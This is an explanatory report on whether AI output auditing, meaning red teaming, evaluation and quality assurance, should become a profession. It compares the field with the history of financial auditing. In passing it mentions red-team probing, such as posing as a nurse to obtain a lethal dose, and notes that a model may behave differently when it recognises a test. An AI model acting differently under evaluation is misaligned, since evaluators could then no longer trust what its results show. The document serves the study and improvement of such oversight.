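# Professionalizing the auditing of AI outputs: credentials, standards and communities of practice

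## What is AI output auditing, and what turns an occupation into a profession?

AI output auditing means checking what an AI system produces against stated expectations to reach a conclusion that others can rely on. The outputs may be answers, summaries, images, computer code or actions. People do this work under several job titles, including red-teamer, evaluator and quality-assurance tester, with no common training or entry requirement. Governments and professional associations are now deciding whether to make it a profession. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government promised to bring together a consortium to work towards one. The AI assurance sector already employs an estimated 12,500 people in Britain. Supporters expect training, certificates and codes of conduct to protect and spread the skill of judging AI outputs, while critics expect them to reduce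 it to a routine.

### What a checker has to decide

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to take for a mild headache, and it recommends 2,000 mg of paracetamol. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this advice to illustrate a dosage error, where the drug is right but the amount is wrong. The usual maximum single dose for an adult is 1,000 mg, so a checker who knows the limit or looks it up can mark the answer wrong.

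Much else in such an answer is harder to classify. For example, the dose might be correct, but the chatbot might never ask whether the person has liver disease. Draelos and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, had physicians mark an answer as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. The physicians also had a category for questions the chatbot should have asked, as when a patient mentions "period bleeding" and the chatbot assumes she has not been through menopause. By contrast, Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, excluded missing information from the error label for their first round of checkers, but the people who later settled the disputed cases sometimes counted it.

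Checkers also miss errors that they would acknowledge if someone pointed them out. Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and asked medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers to check them section by section. The model GPT-5 searched the same answers for errors. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then ruled separately on the disputed sections. A single first-round checker had caught only about a fifth of the errors the adjudicators confirmed, while GPT-5 had caught 71% of those confirmed by the experts and 80% of those confirmed by the fact-checkers. The comparison favors the model somewhat because its own suggestions helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw, but fresh runs without that advantage still found far more errors than one person did.

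Auditors also have to judge how serious an error is. *AskGLP1* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about GLP-1 drugs, a family of diabetes and weight-loss medicines, from patients' online accounts. Its raters called an error major if the conclusion was wrong or missing, and minor if the conclusion still held. Working in pairs, they agreed well on which answers had major errors, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.75 and 0.77 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They could compare the answers with reference answers computed from a database. Farrow and colleagues gave their twelve clinical reviewers a looser task, to judge whether a planted error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 69% of 117 cases. Raw agreement and kappa are different measures, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but it is plausible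 that people agree more readily when they compare an answer with a reference than when they must imagine what a patient would do next. For example, a healthy adult who takes 2,000 mg of paracetamol once will probably come to no harm, but someone who takes that dose four times in a day takes double the daily limit and risks liver damage.

A checker must also ask whether the error would recur. In the *AskGLP1* comparison, each system answered each question once. This is a common way to save effort, but it limits the comparison because language models can give different answers to the same question. If the wrong dose appears in one answer out of twenty, a single run will miss it 95% of the time. Twenty independent runs will still miss it 36% of the time, and a checker needs 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating the identical question also doesn't show how a system would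 answer a parent asking on behalf of a child, so someone has to choose which variations are worth trying.

Records kept for other purposes seldom settle these questions. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested an AI system that reviews patients' prescriptions. The researchers first looked for the right answers in coded health records. Patients' medication changed within three months in 30.8% of cases where a human reviewer had recorded a problem and in 30.2% of cases where the reviewer had recorded none, so the codes could not be used to judge the system's answers. The researchers instead had an experienced clinician judge each issue the system raised, look for issues it had missed, and assess the remedy it proposed.

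### Auditing and its neighbours

AI assurance is the broadest term in the field. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) adopts the UK government's definition of it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Auditing is one part of assurance, and it borrows methods from three kinds of work that people often confuse with it. An evaluation is a designed test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a researcher might put several hundred medication questions to a model and report the share it answers correctly. Red teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, for instance by posing as a nurse to get it to state a lethal dose. AI quality assurance is routine checking, before and after release, that a product meets the requirements of its use, such as a pharmacy's weekly review of a sample of its chatbot's replies. An auditor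 may do all of these things, but the work is an audit only if it ends in a conclusion that a regulator, a buyer or a patient will act on, such as whether the chatbot is fit to answer dosage questions from the public.

Groves and colleagues also distinguish technical audits, which examine a system's inputs and outputs, from compliance audits, which check whether an organisation has completed the required processes. Output auditing is a form of technical audit. A company could pass a compliance audit while its chatbot kept recommending 2,000 mg.

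Usage of the term "audit" is far from settled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of AI systems as integrated wholes and found that nearly two-thirds proposed an approach without applying an existing one. For comparison, it describes aerospace audits, which use independent, external auditors, follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and gather evidence at the same level as the fault in question. AI audits often lack that independence. The level of testing matters too. A model may give the correct dose of paracetamol while the product built on it retrieves the leaflet for a different drug, and testing the model alone would not reveal that error.

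Assessments vary in how independent the assessor is from the developer. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own system. In a second-party assessment, a contractor examines the system for a fee. In a third-party assessment, the reviewer has no contract with the developer. Usage of these terms varies. The UK government uses "third-party" for firms that sell assurance services to the companies they assess, but under the stricter definition given here, those firms are second parties.

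### The parts of a profession

A full profession has a body of knowledge that its members claim as their own, a course of training, an entry test, a code of conduct, and the power to discipline members who break the code. Sometimes the law also gives members a monopoly on the work. AI assurance has only parts of this. The 15 practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but they disagreed about how much of each is needed and how to apply it.

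Sociologists have long argued over how occupations acquire these parts. Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, compared the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order. People begin to do the work full time, then set up a training school, which sooner or later becomes part of a university. Next they form an association, first local and then national, win legal protection for their work, and finally adopt a formal code of ethics. The UK plan starts near the end of this sequence. The consortium's first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, and a certification or registration scheme is to follow later. Wilensky attributed such departures among newer occupations to struggles for power and status, but the UK plan may put a code early simply because a voluntary code costs less to produce than a university course.

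Wilensky doubted that many occupations would ever gain the authority of medicine or law, and his reason applies to AI auditing. Looking back on the paper in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) complained that readers had neglected its most original point, that a profession needs knowledge that is neither so general that laypeople already share it nor so specific that it is "easily programmed". A rule that flags every paracetamol dose above 1,000 mg is too specific, since it takes only a few lines of code, while an instruction to make sure the answer is safe is too general, since anybody could claim to follow it. If AI output auditing has a claim to professional standing, it rests on knowledge that falls between these extremes.

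Andrew Abbott, another sociologist, shifted attention from how professions organise themselves to the work they control. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, a 1986 article on American and English lawyers, and the 1988 book *The System of Professions*, Abbott argued that professions compete for tasks and that this competition determines their history. Pharmacists, doctors, software testers, machine-learning engineers, lawyers and accountancy firms could all claim the job of checking the chatbot's headache advice. Whichever group wins the work earns the fees and also decides, to some extent, what counts as an error. When the medical experts and the fact-checkers in Cecil and Freedman's study ruled on the same disputed sections, they agreed 73% of the time. Cases where only the experts saw an error were about twice as common as cases where only the fact-checkers did.

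### Four kinds of credential

A certification is a statement by some body that a person meets set criteria. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the word only for credentials that non-governmental bodies award through an examination process and that give no legal authority to do the work, such as those in project management. A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do the work. American states often speak of "certifying" teachers, but the Bureau counts this credential as a licence because a state government issues it and the law requires it.

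Registration places a person on an authority's list after the authority has assessed their existing skills and experience. Chartered surveyors in Britain hold a protected title on roughly this basis, though people without the title may also survey buildings. Accreditation is official recognition that an organisation is competent to certify, test or audit. In Britain it comes from UKAS, the national accreditation service. In September 2025 the UK government noted that certificates of competence in AI assurance were already on sale, but that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

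### What an examination cannot reach

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the name tacit knowledge to skills that people can use but cannot fully write down. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example is picking a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi also had discovery in mind. According to the essay *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, the hunches and informed guesses that guide exploration need not take a form that anyone can state as a proposition. An experienced tester's sense that a model is about to go wrong on a certain kind of question looks like an example of tacit knowledge.

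This makes the work hard to professionalize. An examiner can test only what can be put into a question, and the drafters of a standard can require only what they can describe. A professional body has to show outsiders that its members are competent, so it will tend to rely on the part of the skill that can be written down. Wilensky thought that long professional training had to teach both parts, with books and demonstrations for the explicit knowledge and supervised practice for the rest.

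Farrow and colleagues tested how well written criteria alone can detect errors in AI outputs. Medical benchmarks often use a model to score a chatbot's answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should or should not contain. The researchers took a large set of answers, added one of thirteen types of error to each, and scored both versions against the same rubric. Most often, the two versions tied. On HealthBench, the benchmark whose rubrics did best, the probability that the original outscored the damaged version, counting ties as half, was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although clinicians agreed strongly that such errors mattered. When the researchers added a criterion naming the type of error, the grader caught 91% of fabricated evidence but also flagged real studies as fabricated.

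This is good evidence that written criteria catch mainly what their writers foresaw, but weaker evidence for tacit knowledge. A pharmacist who spots a wrong dose uses a number from a reference book, and the rubric failed because nobody had included that number. Some skill that seems tacit just hasn't been written down yet. Unaided judgement can also be unreliable, as individual checkers in Cecil and Freedman's study missed four errors in five. The case for protecting auditors' skill depends on how much trained people notice that neither a list nor a machine would have found, and researchers can measure this.

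### How preserved skill and rigidity would show

The worry about rigidity has also come up in cybersecurity. *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (US National Research Council, 2013) names three dangers: obsolescence, when a standard is out of date by the time people agree on it; ossification, when a standard stops workers from developing their skills further; and false certainty about who is best suited to a job. It advises professionalizing an occupation only when its knowledge and roles are stable, its workforce has observed deficiencies that professionalizing could remedy, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The table lists signs of each danger, and of its opposite, that an observer could check for among AI auditors.

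| What to observe | Skill preserved | Skill gone rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar errors | Auditors find planted errors that no checklist names | Auditors find the listed errors and little else |
| Seriousness | Auditors rank errors by likely consequence, give reasons and record disagreement | Auditors count breaches, and each one weighs the same |
| New kinds of system | Exams and methods change soon after new failures appear | Auditors keep running tests that no longer expose anything |
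| Newcomers | Trainees get better at real cases under supervision | Trainees get better at the exam only |
| Credentials | Holders outperform equally experienced people without one | Holders do no better, yet employers turn the others away |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. If auditors report fewer new faults, they may have stopped looking, or the systems may have improved. Researchers can distinguish the two by planting errors, because they then know how many there are to find. Consistency can also be mistaken for rigidity. The *AskGLP1* raters shared a definition of a major error, and without one nobody could have compared their ratings. An institution may also raise the weakest auditors to an acceptable level while keeping the best from following a hunch, and a study that reports only average performance would miss this.

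## What do AI red-teamers, evaluators and quality-assurance testers do?

Red-teamers look for ways to make a system do harm, evaluators measure what a model can do, and quality-assurance testers check whether a product suits its users. Paid raters and experts such as doctors and lawyers also do much of the checking, usually without these job titles.

### Red-teamers

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. The work typically had four steps: guessing what could go wrong, planning how to test for it, trying to provoke the failure, and proposing a fix. One safety researcher began the day by reading about new AI technology and possible threats, then planned tests with colleagues, set up a test environment, simulated attacks and analysed how the system responded. The resulting written report went to the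 departments that could fix the problems. For a medical chatbot, the report might describe the conversations in which the chatbot gave dangerous advice, show how often this happened, and recommend a change.

Of the 15 people in the main round of interviews, six worked inside technology companies, five in universities, two at firms that sell red teaming and two on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) catalogues studies of manual red teaming with anywhere from fewer than 100 participants to more than 1,000. The participants range from specialists to crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks online.

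After a red-teamer provokes an alarming answer, someone has to decide whether it is harmful. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. One difficulty raised in the interviews was that a model may agree to a dangerous request but give invented instructions that would never work. A red-teamer could count this as a failure because the model should have refused, or dismiss it because nobody could use the answer. Another interviewee could not tell whether prompts about smoking cannabis counted as harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked.

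Such questions call for knowledge that few red-teamers have. One interviewee noted that only a professional could say whether a model's account of making poison gas was accurate, yet none of the 22 interviewees had red-teamed with anyone from outside computer science. Most were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the finding may not hold inside companies. However, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar gap among company employees, most of whom have limited knowledge of linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics.

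The most important skill is finding failures that nobody has listed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the tester's skill and creativity, and that even expert teams may miss new methods of attack. Familiarity with a model can weaken this skill. One person interviewed by Ren and colleagues thought that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where the developers have already put defences.

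Employers can also prevent red-teamers from using their skill. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, the team discussed only the keywords on its list. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began after the software was built, when serious findings are expensive to act on. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the defenders should win. These accounts come from a small group in one country and cannot show how common such pressure is, but they do show that skilled testers can end up doing routine work even when no certificate or standard for red-teamers is the cause.

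### Evaluators

Evaluators work for AI developers, universities, governments and specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. A few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on 12 interviews, several with staff at government agencies in North America and Europe who run evaluations or lead teams that run them.

An evaluator normally delivers a report. One example, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of a Chinese model by British and American government institutes. A chart compares how often Kimi K3 and other models turned a known software weakness into a working attack. Its 95% confidence intervals show how much each score might change with a different sample of similar tasks.

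*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), shows why these intervals matter. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. ISED also wants reports to give the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, and any conflict of interest. It advises evaluators to withhold details that would help attackers, and to keep some test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

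*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out how to produce such results. The Network, made up of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed this guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. Much of the guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026.

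Suppose a hospital asks an evaluator to assess a model that would answer patients' questions about medicines. The evaluator first settles the objective, because choosing the better of two models requires a comparison, while deciding whether either is safe enough requires a threshold and attention to the worst answers. The evaluator then defines the construct, the specific ability that the test should measure. "Stating the correct maximum adult dose in reply to a question in everyday language" would be specific enough if the evaluator also says that it excludes children's doses, but "medical knowledge" would be too vague.

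The evaluator then looks for an existing test that measures this construct. A multiple-choice exam for pharmacists might have poor construct validity here, because recognising the right dose among four options is easier than supplying it to a worried patient. The Network advises reading the questions by hand where possible and checking whether the test is saturated, meaning the best models all score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. The evaluator also has to consider whether the models saw the questions in training.

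After choosing a test, the evaluator writes a protocol that fixes the questions, their format, the model's settings and the scoring. Scoring should be the same for every model. Prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, for example by clarifying the instructions or giving it more time to reason. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score on the same questions will overstate the model's ability, because some of the gain is luck. The Network therefore recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. A 200-question test leaves 40 to 60 questions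 for the final score, and a model that answers 50 of 60 correctly has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 91%. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, since the number of questions in each set matters more.

Evaluators start with small trials to catch mistakes before they become expensive. They should keep full logs of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider and settings. They then debug the evaluation by reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd results. A model may have misread the instructions, found the answers online, or behaved differently because it recognised a test. The company hosting the model may also have served a degraded version.

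Scores alone can hide faults in the test setup. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), all 33 baseline trials that reached one stage failed there because the test computer lacked a feature the software needed. A reader of the results table could easily have blamed the models. The researchers later switched the feature on and reran those stages without calling a model again.

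A good evaluator needs to know how to get a model to perform at its best, and enough about the subject to recognise a strange result. The Frontier Model Forum says people with both kinds of expertise are scarce. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators with three weeks or less before a model's release usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

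### What the guidance leaves out

The Network's document covers only existing automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents (systems that use tools and act over many steps), expert assessment, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It also leaves out how to build a test and interpret the results.

Some of the knowledge on this list was unwritten rather than tacit. In February 2026, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), listed how to test whole systems and what information to share among the problems the Network had yet to settle. By July, the Singaporean and Canadian institutes had published advice on both, and the Network planned to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and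 open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sought comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people. Critics are also filling gaps in the existing guidance. Researchers at Princeton urged NIST to treat reliability as a main objective of evaluation alongside accuracy.

The steps that the Network did write down are better evidence of tacit skill. The Network says evaluators should investigate "substantial discrepancies" between their results and published scores, and look in transcripts for "unexpected model behaviours", but the document defines neither phrase. Two evaluators could follow the same instructions and keep equally complete records, yet only one might notice that the model had misinterpreted the question.

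The omission of interpretation matters most for auditing, because an audit must reach a conclusion. An evaluator could follow every step and still not know whether a score of 83% makes the hospital's chatbot safe to use. The Network also warns that automated grading can push evaluators to test abilities that a machine can score easily instead of the ones they wanted to measure.

### Why counting flags is not auditing

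Suppose an AI grader, a model that scores another model's outputs, checks 1,000 answers and flags 80 as bad. The evaluator knows from earlier checks that the grader flags 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. From these rates, the evaluator can estimate that about 3.5% of the answers are bad, so it would be a mistake to report 8%.

The flags come from two sources. If *b* is the true share of bad answers, the grader correctly flags 0.90 × *b* of all answers and wrongly flags 0.05 × (1 − *b*). Together these make up the 8%:

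0.90 × *b* + 0.05 × (1 − *b*) = 0.08

*b* = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.035

The true rate is about 3.5%, or 35 bad answers. About 32 of the 80 flags are right and 48 are wrong, and the grader has missed three or four bad answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that it works only if the grader does better than random guessing.

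The result depends heavily on the two error rates. If the grader actually flags 8% of good answers, the corrected rate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would explain all 80 flags. If it flags only 2% of them, the rate rises to 6.8%. The evaluator can learn these rates only by having people label a sample of answers and comparing their labels with the grader's.

A small sample leaves the true rate uncertain. If people label 100 good and 100 bad answers and find the error rates given above, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval from zero to about 8%. With 1,000 good answers instead of 100, the interval narrows to between about 1% and 6%. Extra good answers help so much here because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

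Reusing a grader's error rates measured on a different model is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the gap between the shares of correct and incorrect answers that a grader accepts. On biology questions, this gap was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, although the same grader marked both. When Fiedler applied the grader's error rates for one model to both, the corrected comparison ranked the two models in the wrong order with high apparent confidence.

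The correction also depends on the human labels being correct. Single checkers in Cecil and Freedman's study missed most of the confirmed errors, and labels of that quality would distort the grader's measured error rates. Even with perfect labels, the formula gives only the number of bad answers. Someone still has to read the flagged answers to find the 32 real errors, sample the unflagged ones, and decide whether any error could hurt a patient.

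### Quality-assurance testers

The best recent evidence on AI quality assurance comes from *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), which reports 19 interviews with designers, engineers, data scientists, researchers and marketing staff. They checked AI products as part of their jobs, at employers ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Dedicated testers may work more systematically than they did.

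Twelve of the 19 began with what they called a "vibe check", an informal session in which they tried the product to see how it felt. Most teams then gathered users' reactions and asked experts to review outputs, and many ran automated tests. They turned vague aims into criteria they could check. One team, for example, defined "useful" as saving money or improving quality. An evaluation might produce a score, a spreadsheet of rated answers, a set of test questions for future versions, or advice on whether to release the product.

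People can write down some of what they do in a vibe check, though only three interviewees could explain it at all clearly, which makes it look like tacit knowledge. One interviewee noted what he liked and disliked about outputs and turned his reactions into criteria. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, asked whether each reply sounded like a real person, and gave it a mark out of ten in a spreadsheet. She could repeat the procedure, but the marks still depended on her own judgment of dialogue. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) presents a prototype that automates this kind of testing.

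Van der Maden and colleagues regard vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable systems and want researchers to support them. Their interviews show that practitioners value the checks, but the interviews did not measure how many faults the checks find. Researchers could get better evidence by planting known errors in a product and comparing how many are found by informal testers and by testers using a checklist.

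The hardest part of the job seems to be deciding what to do with a result. Seventeen of the 19 struggled to turn their findings into improvements. At one company, staff agreed to measure "groundedness", whether the customer's documents supported each answer, largely because people objected to it least. When an interviewee asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, nobody had a plan beyond monitoring the trend. In another case, a young Black woman found a chatbot patronizing. The team accepted her judgement but could not tell whether to change the chatbot's tone, the length of its replies or its persona.

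A skilled tester can trace a bad answer to its cause. If a pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong dose, the model may have ignored the leaflet, the search system may have retrieved the wrong leaflet, or the leaflet itself may be out of date. These faults need different fixes, and a lower score would not show which one occurred. Timing also matters. One interviewee said that when testers reported problems late, teams often released the products without fixing them.

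### Paid raters and domain experts

Evaluators also check AI graders against labels from people, many of whom have little say in how their work is organised. An engineer told Ren and colleagues that companies had outsourced the labelling of harmful content to large contractors because there was so much AI-generated material. Most companies in that study offered no formal psychological support. At one of them, men who disliked reviewing AI-generated pornography left or moved to other tasks, and managers gradually gave the work to women. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends more secure employment for red-teamers and a routine for stepping out of the hostile roles they play during testing.

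Such conditions could also make the workforce less skilled at judging outputs, because experienced people leave and those who remain have less reason to raise awkward cases. The interviews do not measure this effect. A professional body that set rules only for credentialed auditors could easily overlook the people who do the labelling.

Domain experts face different limits. *JudgmentBench* (2026) instructed its legal experts to spend no more than 20 minutes on one evaluation, even if they felt a precise answer needed longer. Some evaluations involved documents of more than 100 pages. An expert who spent the full hour allowed for a group of three evaluations reading one such document would have had about 36 seconds a page. When comparing two answers, experts also had to pick a winner even if the choice felt like a coin toss. Such limits control costs, but they can make a quick impression look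 like a considered opinion.

Expert panels are also hard to reassemble. *EuroExec* (2026) used human experts to judge AI answers to 413 questions about executive decisions. The researchers warned that another panel would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models would become harder as they lost access to the original experts and might eventually require repeating the whole study.

### How quickly tests and skills go out of date

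Some tests lose their value within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored below 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, so evaluators could no longer rely on the test to separate people from machines. The gap of almost 30 points also shows how much a result can depend on elicitation.

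Harder tests take longer to build and check. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, tracks how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, this time is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. Timing one person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, so each new comparison with human performance takes longer than the last.

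Publishing a test's questions can also spoil it, because developers may train later models on them. ISED thinks evaluators can reduce this risk substantially only by withholding a large proportion of the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a scheme that takes this approach, testing models on data they have not seen. However, trainees cannot practise on questions that nobody outside the institute may read.

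Red-teamers' knowledge goes out of date in a similar way. A manager told one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees to use his imagination, because the engineers would already have fixed any weakness that people had described online. An exam on last year's failures would therefore test knowledge of old weaknesses more than current skill. Other parts of the work last longer. Rogan and Gladen's correction is almost fifty years old and still works for AI graders, and the reason for keeping tuning questions separate from final ones does not depend on which model is being tested.

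## How did financial auditing become a profession, and did that make audits reliable?

In the mid-nineteenth century, anyone in Britain could set up as an accountant, and clients had little way of telling good accountants from bad. AI evaluators and their clients are in a similar position today. Accountants responded by introducing examinations and, much later, compulsory procedures. After a run of scandals, the US Congress created a body to inspect auditors' work. These measures made auditors more competent and more careful, but companies still pay their own auditors.

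### The first societies of accountants

Auditing was not the main reason accountants organised. Scottish accountants depended heavily on bankruptcy work. In *An analysis of the factors influencing the formation and policies*, a study of Scottish accounting bodies, Kedslie concludes that proposed changes to bankruptcy law did more than anything else to bring about the first societies. Edinburgh's accountants formed their society in 1853 and obtained a royal charter in 1854. They charged apprentices 100 guineas, examined candidates orally from 1855, and added written papers in 1864.

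In England and Wales, five societies with more than 500 members in total merged in 1880. Their petition, printed in ICAEW's *Royal Charter of the 11th May 1880*, lists winding up companies and handling bankruptcies ahead of auditing in its description of accountants' work. The petitioners proposed three examinations and five years' service as an articled clerk, a trainee in a practising accountant's office. They also wanted to bar members from running other businesses or splitting their fees with people in other occupations.

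The rules were meant to ensure competence. The examinations tested bookkeeping and commercial law, and during five years in an office trainees could develop judgement that examinations couldn't test. *Constructing the 'Well Qualified' Chartered Accountant in England and Wales* (Anderson, Edwards and Chandler, 2005) shows that the rules also kept people out. Before starting their training, most candidates had to pass a preliminary examination that included Latin, Euclid's geometry and English history. The institute's secretary defended such subjects as "the basis of culture", while a correspondent wrote to *The Accountant* in 1892 that the examination's main purpose was to keep "the profession select". About a third of candidates failed it between 1882 and 1900. Joining as an associate then cost ten guineas, roughly a tenth of a newly qualified accountant's yearly salary.

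People already in practice in 1880 could join based on their experience. Non-members could still call themselves accountants because the institute had no exclusive right to the word.

New York went further with a law, approved by the governor on 17 April 1896, that reserved the title "certified public accountant" for people who qualified under a state board of examiners (text printed in *Certified Public Accountants*). Frank Broaker helped draft the bill, sat on the first board, helped write the first examination and received certificate number 1, according to the Journal of Accountancy (1998). But Webster, in *Some Early Accountancy Examiners*, counted 644 certificates issued by seven states between 1896 and 1905, most of them with the examination waived. Webster thought this proper, and a new profession does need first members. Still, a client who hired a certified accountant in 1900 was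 probably relying more on the accountant's reputation than on any test.

New York University opened its school of commerce only in 1900, after the state's accountants pressed for it. Legal protection therefore came before the university course, the reverse of the order Wilensky found typical.

### Compulsory audits and the stock that did not exist

In the United States, most companies could still choose whether to have an audit. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies to file accounts certified by an independent accountant when they offered securities to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could require these companies to file certified accounts every year. The two laws guaranteed accountants a market but left them to decide most of what an audit involved.

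In December 1938, a fraud at the drug company McKesson and Robbins exposed the weakness of this arrangement. The company's president, known as F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. He and his brothers had forged the paperwork for a large trade in crude drugs, and about $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets did not exist. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had examined the documents but had not inspected the stock in the warehouses or written to the supposed customers to confirm what they owed, and the profession's standards did not require them to do either. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants made both steps normal procedure.

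This improved the method of auditing, because a forged invoice is much less likely to deceive an auditor who has visited the warehouse. But the profession wrote the rule only after somebody had exploited the gap, just as the medical rubrics that Farrow and colleagues tested mainly caught the errors their writers had foreseen. A rule about counting stock also couldn't help much if an auditor had a reason to be lenient with the client.

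### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to keep debts out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accountancy firms and had plenty of qualified staff. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company. Refusing to approve the accounts would have put this income at risk. This does not prove that Andersen approved them to protect its fees, but Congress treated auditors' lack of independence as a large part of the problem.

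The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited, and gave a committee of independent directors the job of choosing the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former SEC chairmen had spoken in favor of forcing companies to change auditors regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies also still pay for their own audits, although the directors who choose the auditor are independent of the company's managers.

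### What the inspectors find

Every year the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. In 2024 its staff reviewed parts of more than 800 audits at 171 firms. The most quoted result is the share of audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) defines this as a fault so significant that, in the staff's view, the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. For example, an auditor might have accepted a client's estimate of a factory's value without testing the figures behind it.

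An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit industry, reports that inspectors reviewed 312 audits at the six largest firms in 2025 and only one was linked to a restatement, a correction of accounts already published. About 40 of the 312 audits were deficient. The near absence of restatements is weaker reassurance than it seems, because inspectors review parts of an audit and do not redo it.

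The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The figures come from the PCAOB's staff report and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
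| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | – |

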